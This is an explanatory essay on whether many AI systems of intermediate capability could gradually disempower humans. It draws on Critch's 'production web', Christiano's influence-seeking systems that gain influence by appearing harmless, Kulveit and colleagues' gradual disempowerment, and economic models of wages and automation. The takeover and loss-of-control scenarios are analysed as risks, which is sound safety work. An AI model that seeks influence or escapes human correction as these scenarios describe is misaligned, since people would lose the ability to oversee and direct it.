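# Whether many AI systems of intermediate capability could disempower humans without any one of them dominating

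## What would it mean for many AI systems to disempower people?

Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) has concerned a single system. In the usual account, a laboratory builds a machine far more capable than any person, and the machine hides its aims for a while, then takes control before anyone can respond. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) called this the "stereotyped image" of an AI catastrophe and thought failure would probably look different.

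A second body of work is about a world with many AI systems, none of them strong enough to take control alone. People might still lose control of economic and political life, because together the systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. This is a hypothesis about what could happen once machines can replace people across much of the economy. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says it feels very uncertain about how likely the various versions of it are.

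In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave an early example. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then raises its profits by replacing the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software. Later an algorithm-run venture fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials between other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, mines, factories and banks can keep growing and trading with one another while hardly any of their activity serves people, even though no machine has attacked anyone. Alexander did not expect this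 future, because he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably arrive too abruptly for anyone to build such an economy first.

### Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the argument so far, describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Population size and average income don't measure this. A population could grow, eat well and live to a hundred, yet have no way to close a factory, change a law or stop a war.

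Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing work to a machine does not by itself disempower people. Those who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city council that lets software schedule its buses has lost little while it can still check the results, dismiss the supplier and rehire dispatchers. Its position is much weaker once the dispatchers have retired and nobody on the staff understands the timetable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves "permanent human disempowerment" for cases with no realistic way back. It treats this outcome as separate from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, since people might survive and prosper under it.

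Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from the more severe absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure even basic needs or freedoms. To see how relative disempowerment is possible, suppose that yearly output is 100 units. People direct 90 of them through their spending, savings and taxes, and AI-run organisations direct the other 10. A generation later, output has grown to 10,000 units, and people direct 300 of them. If the population has not changed, the average person is more than three times as rich, but people's share of the total has fallen from 90 per cent to 3.

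The fall in people's share of money matters because the supply of some things, such as land and legislators' attention, does not grow with output. Buyers with 3 per cent of the money will lose most contests for these things to buyers with 97 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as one route to absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures. People might still have influence from other sources, though, such as holding all the votes.

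For that reason, Kulveit and colleagues also apply the two degrees to culture and the state. They compare relative cultural disempowerment with the position of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider audience than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In government, elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to propose, draft and interpret the laws. The line between the degrees is not sharp. Kulveit and colleagues count people who live like cattle on an industrial farm, with food and shelter but no say in anything, as absolutely disempowered, even though they would have everything they need to stay alive.

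This literature explains people's current influence in terms of "alignment", a word it uses in two ways. An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its owner or user wants. An institution such as a market or a government is aligned, in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues use, to the degree that it gives people what they want. Part of that alignment is explicit, because people steer institutions by voting, buying or striking. The rest is implicit, because institutions depend on people's work and cooperation. For example, a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough people willing to pay taxes and serve.

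The *labour share*, the part of national income that people receive for their work, is a rough gauge of this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent in the United States and say it has been stable for over a century. A machine that replaces a worker can do what its owner wants and still remove one reason the company had to accommodate its workforce. Institutions could therefore, at least in principle, serve people less and less even if each AI system is intent-aligned.

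Disempowerment need not be unpleasant. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI systems expertly managing a society of happy people, and that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. It is concerned about a handover that people make unintentionally and that few of them would endorse. Under the definition above, even the happy population has lost power, but whether it should have kept that power is a separate, moral question.

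### Intermediate capability

A system of *intermediate capability* can do much human work more cheaply than people, but could not alone overpower governments or the rest of the economy. This is a working definition, not an established technical term, and it concerns strategic power, which test scores predict poorly. An AI system of 2026 may beat experts at mathematics and still be unable to overpower a state, which has territory, soldiers, power stations and AI systems of its own. Strategic power also depends on the competition, so a model that would be formidable on its own is much less formidable if fifty others are equally capable.

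The definition is imprecise at both ends. "Much human work" has no agreed threshold, and a system that could not overpower a large state might be able to overpower a small one. The lower limit matters because society would still depend on human labour as it does now if AI systems could not replace people. Above that limit, even quite limited systems can cause trouble. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can be hard to control without surpassing people in every field, if institutions deploy it at sufficient scale or connect it to consequential decisions.

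The contrasting case is a *dominant system*, a single AI system (counting copies that act as one) that could impose its will on everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. The American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 is a common but doubtful comparison, because the first stock of bombs was small and the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a great deal of territory and much of its army. An actor that gained and used such a lead could establish a *singleton*, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A human world government could also be a singleton.

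In a *multipolar world*, by contrast, several or many actors hold power and none of them dominates. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short reference entry, defines the term as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Under this definition, the actors could be rival states run by people, as they are today, or rival companies and armies that are automated and have no people in charge. The absence of a dominant actor is therefore weak evidence that people remain in control.

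### What there can be many of

"Many AI systems" can refer to running copies, the underlying models, the companies that own them or the states that have authority over them. Suppose one company trains one model and runs a million copies of it for customers in fifty countries. There are a million systems if we count copies, one if we count models or owners, and fifty if we count states with some legal authority over the business.

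Which count matters depends on the danger. If each copy works for a different customer, with different instructions and information, the copies may compete and bargain with one another, much as people with identical schooling would. But a flaw in the model is present in every copy. Gradient Institute, in *scaling sameness*, describes how a single unusual input can trigger the same error in all the agents that share a model. This is a *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail or misbehave at the same time because of a shared cause. It is hard to spot because every agent gives the same confident answer, which looks to a human supervisor like successful cross-checking.

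If three companies owned ten thousand distinct AI models, their boards of directors would have enormous power and most other people would have little. Kulveit and colleagues note that the existing debate often concerns this concentration of power in a small group of humans. They add that a great deal of power could also pass to the AI systems, at the expense of humans generally. The first outcome can lead to the second if the owners come to depend on systems that they no longer understand well enough to overrule.

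If the million copies pursued a common aim and could jointly overpower everyone else, they would count as one dominant system, however many computers they ran on. Whether copies of a model would act together is an empirical question.

### One or many, sudden or gradual

The number of AI systems involved in a loss of control is independent of how fast it happens. One system or many could conceivably disempower people, either suddenly or gradually. Discussions of AI risk often link the two distinctions. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies sudden loss of control as a single-agent risk and gradual loss of control as a multi-agent one.

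| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant actor** | A system improves itself rapidly and overpowers everyone else within weeks. | One company's system extends its lead a little each year, until no coalition could resist it. |
| **Many actors** | In a war or disaster, automated systems with many different owners fail together, and people cannot regain control. | Companies and governments replace people step by step, as in Alexander's battery company. |

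The combination of one actor and a slow rise gets the least attention of the four, though it has had defenders. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a forum post from August 2019, is one defense of it. "Soft takeoff" means a comparatively slow climb to very high capability.

Christiano described how people could suddenly lose control to many AI systems. He feared that training would produce some *influence-seeking systems*, whose behaviour tends to preserve and expand their own influence. While people can still correct them, such systems gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. In his scenario, a conflict between states, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster then causes a few automated systems to go wrong. The disruption pushes other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and the failures spread until recovery is impossible.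 People are left with capable influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot remove.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a simpler case that involves no influence-seeking. Two countries set their detection systems to answer any apparent attack with total retaliation, one system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Critch also describes a "production web" of automated companies that learns to operate without human input, over a period of years in one version of the story and within about two years in another. Competition among the companies, not the pace of change, drives both versions.

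A fast failure can follow years of slow, uneventful adoption. Chin's historical parallel for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when leading American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour and almost a trillion dollars of market value vanished along the way. A single large sell order and the responses of high-frequency trading algorithms set it off. Chin observes that automated trading had taken years to spread, while the collapse took minutes. The parallel is limited, because the market recovered and nobody lost their autonomy.

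### Origins of the idea

The argument developed over roughly a decade. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed multipolar outcomes in 2014, though it is better known for its account of a single dominant system. Alexander wrote about the "ascended economy" in 2016, prompted by his review of *Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of emulated human minds. Christiano published his two-part picture of failure in March 2019. In March 2021 Critch, who cited Alexander among his predecessors, added the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that continues regardless of which actors carry out its steps. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues developed the concept of "gradual disempowerment" and extended the analysis from the economy to culture and the state.

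## How could competition remove people from control if no system seeks power?

Critch's production web, a scenario in which no machine sets out to take control, begins when several technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle quarrels between colleagues without them. Firms in nearly every industry buy it, and some use it to replace their chief executives. Firms that leave most decisions to people begin to fall behind and come under strong pressure to automate too.

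*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which the most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster than the rest, and increasingly trade with one another. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given a site, raw materials, electricity and some 3D printers. Eventually the group can operate without any input from outside companies. One of the firms develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have let all their workers go, with generous retirement packages.

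Each firm roughly maximises production in its own industry. Its actual objectives lie in a large network of parameters that developers tuned for business success and nobody can read. People get plentiful goods at very low prices. Because banks are too slow for them, the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. Antitrust law offers little help because it focuses on harm to consumers, who seem better off than ever. Even the firms' own board members cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the facilities are well defended and supply most basic needs. Production continues to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

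### The same ending by different routes

Critch retells the story with the steps in a different order, so that coding assistants replace engineers before software takes over management. In another version, some banks adapt by automating and keep the firms' business, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how society will benefit. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they can't achieve one without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them.

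All three versions have the same outcome, so they illustrate Critch's idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing the destination. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to drop out. By analogy, correcting or shutting down one AI company may achieve little.

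Critch attributes this robustness to a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure. Firms that automate gain business and firms that refuse lose it, regardless of who owns them. Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent with its own aims. Focusing on the loop suggests reducing the competitive pressure or changing the terms on which firms deal with one another, whereas focusing on individual AI systems suggests giving each a strong preference against marginalising people. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and "arguably necessary". He does not think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

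The three stories illustrate what would happen if competitive pressure were strong enough to overcome every local difference. Whether it is that strong needs a separate argument, because one author giving three stories the same ending does not show that the ending is hard to avoid.

### Ten firms

In an invented example, ten firms use AI to prepare tax returns for 1,000 customers each. A return costs $75 to prepare and $20 for an accountant to review. The firms charge $100, so they make $5 on each return. Customers cannot judge the quality of a return, so they buy the cheapest, and any firm can take on more customers.

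Five of the firms drop the review and cut their price to $80. They still make $5 per return. Customers leave the other five firms, and the cheap ones now have 2,000 customers each.

Now suppose one of the five firms restores review, which raises its cost per return back to $95. If it still charges $80, it loses $15 on every return, or $30,000 in all, and cannot continue for long. If it raises its price to $100, its customers move to the four cheaper firms, which end up with 2,500 each. In both cases, just as many people eventually buy unreviewed returns as before, but from the other four firms.

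If a rule requires review at all ten firms, every firm has costs of $95, the price returns to about $100, and no firm loses customers by complying. Customers pay $20 more than they did for an unreviewed return. If all ten managers had wanted to keep their accountants, the rule lets them do what none could afford to do alone. The rule could also be a private agreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, one anonymous participant suggested that AI developers jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it.

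Even with the rule, a firm can save $20 a return by secretly skipping the review, and an eleventh firm in a country without the rule can undercut all ten, much as the laxer countries do in Critch's version with the banks.

Firms might also keep human reviewers who no longer really check the decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of oversight, but says it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. If the law requires only an accountant's signature, the ten firms will compete to get signatures cheaply. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" already makes many automated decision systems sound safer than they are.

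### Four pressures to adopt AI

The tax firms illustrate competition, the first of four pressures that Kulveit and colleagues expect to drive the adoption of AI. They think adoption will extend well beyond routine tasks, because AI systems may eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that insists on close human oversight would then be at a disadvantage even if its products were just as good.

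Another pressure comes from scale. Training one accountant takes years, but a company can copy a program for the cost of the computing power, run it day and night, and sell it in every country at once. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to gaps in regulation. Employers have to respect minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while few equivalent costs apply to software. These costs can make a program cheaper than an equally productive person, even if the two would otherwise cost the same. This advantage depends on the law, and a legislature could remove it by taxing the two alike.

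The last pressure, *anticipatory disinvestment*, begins before the software can replace anyone. Students who expect AI to prepare tax returns in ten years choose another profession, and firms stop training juniors. The supply of accountants shrinks, which makes automation more necessary and encourages more investment in it. In the example, a rule that restored review after ten years might cost far more than $20 a return, because few people would still know how to do the work.

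People who keep their jobs may also lose skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the abilities a reliable overseer needs. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation, and they think better design and working practices could counteract the effect.

### When competition rewards keeping people

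So far the customers have ignored mistakes. Now suppose that one unreviewed return in 100 contains an error that costs $3,000 in penalties, and that an accountant would have caught it. The average loss is $30 per return, more than the $20 cost of review. A firm that has to compensate its customers would lose money by dropping its accountants, and customers who know the error rate would pay extra for a reviewed return even if the firm owed them nothing.

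But the software may improve. If it makes one error in 200 returns, the average loss falls to $15 a return, and dropping review saves $5 a return even for a firm that pays for every mistake. Review breaks even at one error in 150 returns. Liability and customer trust protect the accountants' role only while their review catches enough errors to cover its cost.

Human involvement can therefore fall without a fall in safety, though discussions of AI races often treat the two as the same. At one error in 200, customers get a cheaper service with full compensation for mistakes, but the accountants are still replaced. The early steps of the production web require nothing worse. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has given AI companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. He may well be right, but a firm has less reason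 to supervise a system that reliably follows instructions.

Some practitioners already describe human review as temporary. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated human approval as the current default, and many expected supervision to loosen. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The exception was a defence surveillance case, in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions regardless of what the technology can do.

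Speed also matters much more in some industries than in others. A securities trader who waits a minute for approval may miss the opportunity. A builder who waits three months for a planning permit loses almost nothing by having someone spend an afternoon on the drawings. Competition should push people out of the trader's business much sooner than the builder's, unless automation also speeds up permits.

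Research on races between AI developers also suggests that the pressure depends on circumstances. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises several economic models. In one, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms share the risk of a disaster. They race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people responded to their opponent's previous move and were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. The game made unsafe development faster, so it can show how people respond to that advantage but not how large it is in a real industry.

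### Airlines and emissions tests

Critch acknowledges that competition does not always lower standards, citing a 2020 report by Will Hunt that found signs of a gentle race to the top in aviation's adoption of AI. According to Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, Hunt's interviews and analysis indicated that the industry was using automation for maintenance forecasts, route planning and decision support, but was not handing over full control of flights. Aviation is a useful test because airlines face strong competition and have thin profit margins. They also have strict regulators, and firms are unusually open about their mistakes. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus retracted it.

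The airline accident record is also reassuring. In 1978 the United States deregulated its airlines economically, which exposed them to price competition, but it kept safety regulation. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that accidents per million flights fell by 54 per cent between the decade before deregulation and the decade after, roughly in line with the earlier trend. Competition may still have had some effect on safety. Rose, in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, particularly at smaller carriers. She estimated that an increase in an airline's operating margin from 5 to 10 per cent was associated with about 5 per cent fewer accidents the following year, and over 15 per cent fewer fatal ones.

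Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, blamed the crashes partly on cost-cutting and schedule pressure from competition with Airbus, and found that the regulator's oversight was grossly insufficient. Software on the aircraft could push the nose down automatically. Boeing expected pilots to correct any malfunction, but most of them did not know the software existed. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would react within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. The pilots therefore had much less control than their position in the cockpit implied.

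Standards slipped more routinely in vehicle emissions testing. New York State licenses private garages to test cars at a fixed price, so they cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Most garages also sold repairs, so they had a reason to keep these customers by being lenient. For each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, garages passed about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, showed no such pattern. The effect was small, but it persisted even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences.

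Credit ratings followed a similar pattern. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch became a substantial rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Regulation seems to have helped with ratings of governments. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate these ratings for market share.

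The main difference between these industries is who suffers when standards fall. Airline crashes kill the airline's own customers and are widely reported, whereas a driver wants the car to pass its emissions test and other people breathe the exhaust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes a similar point about medicines, where regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make companies bear more of the consequences of unsafe products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI lacks most of these protections and that customers struggle to judge how safe a system is.

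Better protections of this sort would reduce the number of dangerous AI products. They would do less to prevent disempowerment, because its harm, like that of pollution, is spread across many people. Someone who buys an unreviewed tax return saves $20 and bears only a tiny share of any loss of human control over the economy, and no court could calculate the damages from that loss. This is a reason to expect the market to provide too little human control even where it provides good products, and it is the strongest part of Critch's case.

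### How capable the systems would have to be

Systems of intermediate capability could carry out the early steps of the production web. Software that manages staff, writes code or runs a bank more cheaply than people counts as intermediate, and so do systems that let automated firms trade with one another faster than regulators can follow.

A self-sufficient economy would have to mine its own ore, make its own chips and repair its own power stations without human help, which requires machines that can do nearly all physical work as well as office work. It could still be multipolar, because no single system in it would have to be able to overpower a government. But it requires much more capable machines than replacing managers and engineers does, and until it exists the firms need people, who can strike or refuse to sell.

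The well-defended facilities are a harder problem for the story. If one firm could hold off an army, its AI would be close to a dominant system. If the firms could do so only together, competitive pressure would not explain why they defend each other. Critch's version with the banks has a better answer: governments hesitate because their citizens rely on the firms to survive. Firms can create that dependence simply by being cheap and reliable.

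The AI systems in Critch's fastest version are well above intermediate capability, since they could overpower governments. Its automated organisations use lethal drones to encourage heads of state to give up their nuclear weapons, and they build factories that each produce five more factories a day.

The final depletion of land, water and oxygen would require industry vastly larger than today's. It would also require firms to keep expanding after expansion had stopped benefiting their owners. Christiano has objected that a firm whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders would go on serving them. Without the final depletion, the production web leaves people alive and possibly rich, but dependent on firms they can no longer direct.

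## What happens to people's economic influence when AI systems use other AI systems instead of human labour?

Today's firms need people as both workers and customers, but the firms in the production web need them as neither and so can ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues note that American consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), alongside a labour share (the part of GDP paid to workers) of around 60 per cent. The two figures are connected, since people can buy coffee mainly because they are paid for their work, and the farmers, hauliers and baristas who supply it work mostly because they are paid.

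According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 53.0 per cent of nonfarm business output as pay in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This series leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households and covers about three quarters of GDP, so it is not the same measure as the 60 per cent. Consumers were still spending at a yearly rate of $22.3 trillion that quarter, about 6 per cent more than a year earlier before adjusting for inflation, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). Spending can grow while the labour share falls because total income is growing and people also live on savings, property and public payments. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

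### Renting instead of hiring

An AI-run freight company with 200 dispatchers that wanted to double its business would have to find another 200 people, train them and offer them more than they earn elsewhere. If it cut their pay or treated them badly, the dispatchers could strike or quit. Some may also refuse to send a lorry full of chemicals to an illegal dump. Even if they have no shares or votes, they have some say over the company because it can't move freight without them.

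Once software can do the dispatching, the company can rent computing power and run 200 more copies of a program. It doesn't have to persuade the copies to join or stay, and it can give up the capacity when business is slow. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage when employers have this alternative, and harmful industries to find competent workers easily. The original dispatchers lose bargaining power even if they keep their jobs, because the company can replace them within days. A program might still refuse to arrange the illegal dumping, but its developer decides what it refuses, so the check would depend on one developer instead of the consciences of 200 people.

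A freight company that rents AI systems to replace its dispatchers still depends on human labour. The data centre that runs the systems needs chips and electricity, and people build the chips, maintain the power lines and guard the site. A strike by power engineers would stop the company as surely as a strike by its own dispatchers would have. AI labour therefore at first moves the company's dependence on people further up its supply chain. That dependence ends only when its suppliers, and their suppliers, have automated as well.

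People would also still matter as customers. *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), describes two stages that the economists Korinek and Lockwood distinguish. In the earlier stage, labour's share of income falls a long way but people remain the main consumers, so firms still have to make things people want. In the later stage, AI both produces and consumes. This consumption need not involve desire or enjoyment. For example, an automated mine buys robots, and the automated robot factory buys ore. The paper sets the later stage aside because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts. But that stage matters more for disempowerment, because people could lose influence as buyers only if something else were doing the buying.

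### When a machine can do the same task

Suppose a translator charges $40 an hour and a program starts doing the same work equally well for $3. Her customers have no reason to pay more than $3, so she can accept that rate or look for other work. If plenty of other work still needs people, she may end up better paid than before, because cheap translation makes the rest of the economy more productive. But if little such work is left and many people want it, her wage falls towards the cost of a machine whatever job she takes.

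Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built this reasoning into a model of the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can.) They divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those that need less than a certain amount of computation, and this limit rises as computing improves. The tasks are complements, so more of one is a poor substitute for less of another, just as extra engines don't make up for missing wheels.

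Machines then spread over the automated tasks while people concentrate on the rest. If K is the amount of capital (machines of all sorts), L the amount of labour and s the share of tasks that machines can do, each automated task gets K/s of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − s) of labour. As long as K/s is larger, labour is scarcer and people earn more than machines. When the two are equal, there are too few human-only tasks to keep everyone busy, so some people have to compete with machines directly. Since workers are interchangeable in the basic model, everyone's wage then drops to what a machine earns.

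In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are strong complements. The table follows from their equations, with the capital stock held fixed.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
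| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold while machines take over four fifths of all tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent as machines take over the next tenth. Output barely changes at the end. The top row is unrealistic, since no modern economy leaves its machines idle, but wages also rise and then fall in less extreme cases. Partial automation may strengthen workers until late in the process. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that people's economic position is safe, and a government that waited for wages to fall would have little time to respond.

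In the same model, wages have already collapsed at 95 per cent automation, when the human-only tasks occupy just 55 per cent of the workforce. But every task is essential, so production would stop if everyone stopped work. Wages are low because people compete with one another for the remaining tasks, and a union that included all of them could still demand a great deal. Once machines can do the last task, a strike by all humans would only cut output from 11 to 10. Real firms keep stocks and find workarounds, so a strike before that point would do less damage at first than the model implies, but it is plausible that workers would lose their pay before they lost the ability to stop the economy.

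### Four paths for wages

The table holds capital fixed, but owners would build more machines as automation made them more profitable. The extra machines would help workers by making the remaining human tasks scarcer relative to capital. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate four versions, each starting with workers receiving 66 per cent of income.

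In the business-as-usual version, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year and never reaches zero. Output and wages grow by about 2 per cent a year indefinitely, which resembles the past century. In the baseline AGI version, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. In an aggressive version, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. Output growth rises sharply in both AGI versions, and in the baseline it settles at 18 per cent a year.

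In the remaining version, automation is rapid at first, but a long tail of difficult tasks follows. Wages collapse early, as in the aggressive version, but recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which later summarises the same scenarios, explains that wages can fall when automation is too quick, even if it is never complete. A recovery may also take much longer than nine years. Irwin and colleagues cite Engels' Pause, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated while output per worker grew rapidly.

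These simulations are illustrations, because Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and nobody knows how the difficulty of human tasks is distributed. The model also has a single representative household, which owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. When wages collapse, that household collects the same money as a return on its machines. In a real country, the people who lose their wages and the people who own the machines would often be different. The model also has no AI-run firms that could keep the proceeds.

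Differences between workers also matter. In one extension of the model, each worker can do tasks only up to some level of difficulty and loses their scarcity value when machines reach that level. A shrinking group of superstars then earns ever higher wages, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. Total pay could look healthy even though most people had no leverage.

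### Tasks that remain bottlenecks

The best economic argument for people keeping their influence is that some tasks will still need human labour. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls these tasks "weak links". He points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people today have access to 100 million times more transistors than people in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Something else must be limiting their productivity, and whoever supplies it can charge for it.

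In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how strong the effect could be. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. They use a σ of 0.3, which makes substitution hard. Making machines infinitely productive at all the work software now does, about 2 per cent of GDP, would raise output by less than 2 per cent. Doing the same for every cognitive task, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by a little under a fifth, because the other two thirds would still limit output.

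Workers' long-run share of income depends on whether people keep any tasks that machines can't do. If machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent. If people permanently keep even a small set of tasks (3 per cent of them in one simulation), capital's share eventually falls to zero, because machines become so abundant that almost all income goes to the people doing what machines can't. In an intermediate case, where human tasks dwindle but never disappear, capital's share stays at around 37 per cent. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

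Nobody can yet tell which of these futures is coming. In the slower of two simulations, which continues the historical pattern of American business, growth follows nearly the same path in all three cases for about 75 years. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it shows how much the outcome depends on those tasks. The historical estimates behind both simulations are also fragile, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call heroic.

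Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to bottlenecks, which economists regard as serious constraints. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

Even if the economists are right about growth, the tasks that limit GDP are not always the ones that limit AI-run firms. Parents depend on kindergartens, but an automated mine that sells ore to an automated robot factory can produce just as much without kindergartens or good dementia care. Rewiring is different because factories need it. Human work gives people leverage over AI-run firms only when those firms need it and can't get it elsewhere, and the most durable human jobs may not be of this kind.

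### Ten per cent of the capital

People could lose every job and still have influence as owners. In a hypothetical example, the world has 100 units of capital, of which people direct 90 and AI-run firms direct 10. Both earn a 10 per cent return each year. People spend half of their earnings on food, houses and holidays, so their capital grows by 5 per cent. The firms reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 10 per cent.

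After 47 years each side directs about half of all capital, and people are roughly ten times richer than at the start. After 100 years the firms have about 137,800 units and people have about 11,800, which makes people about 130 times richer than at the start but leaves them with about 8 per cent of capital. The firms can reach this share just by consuming less than people do, even if they invest no better and nobody takes anything from people.

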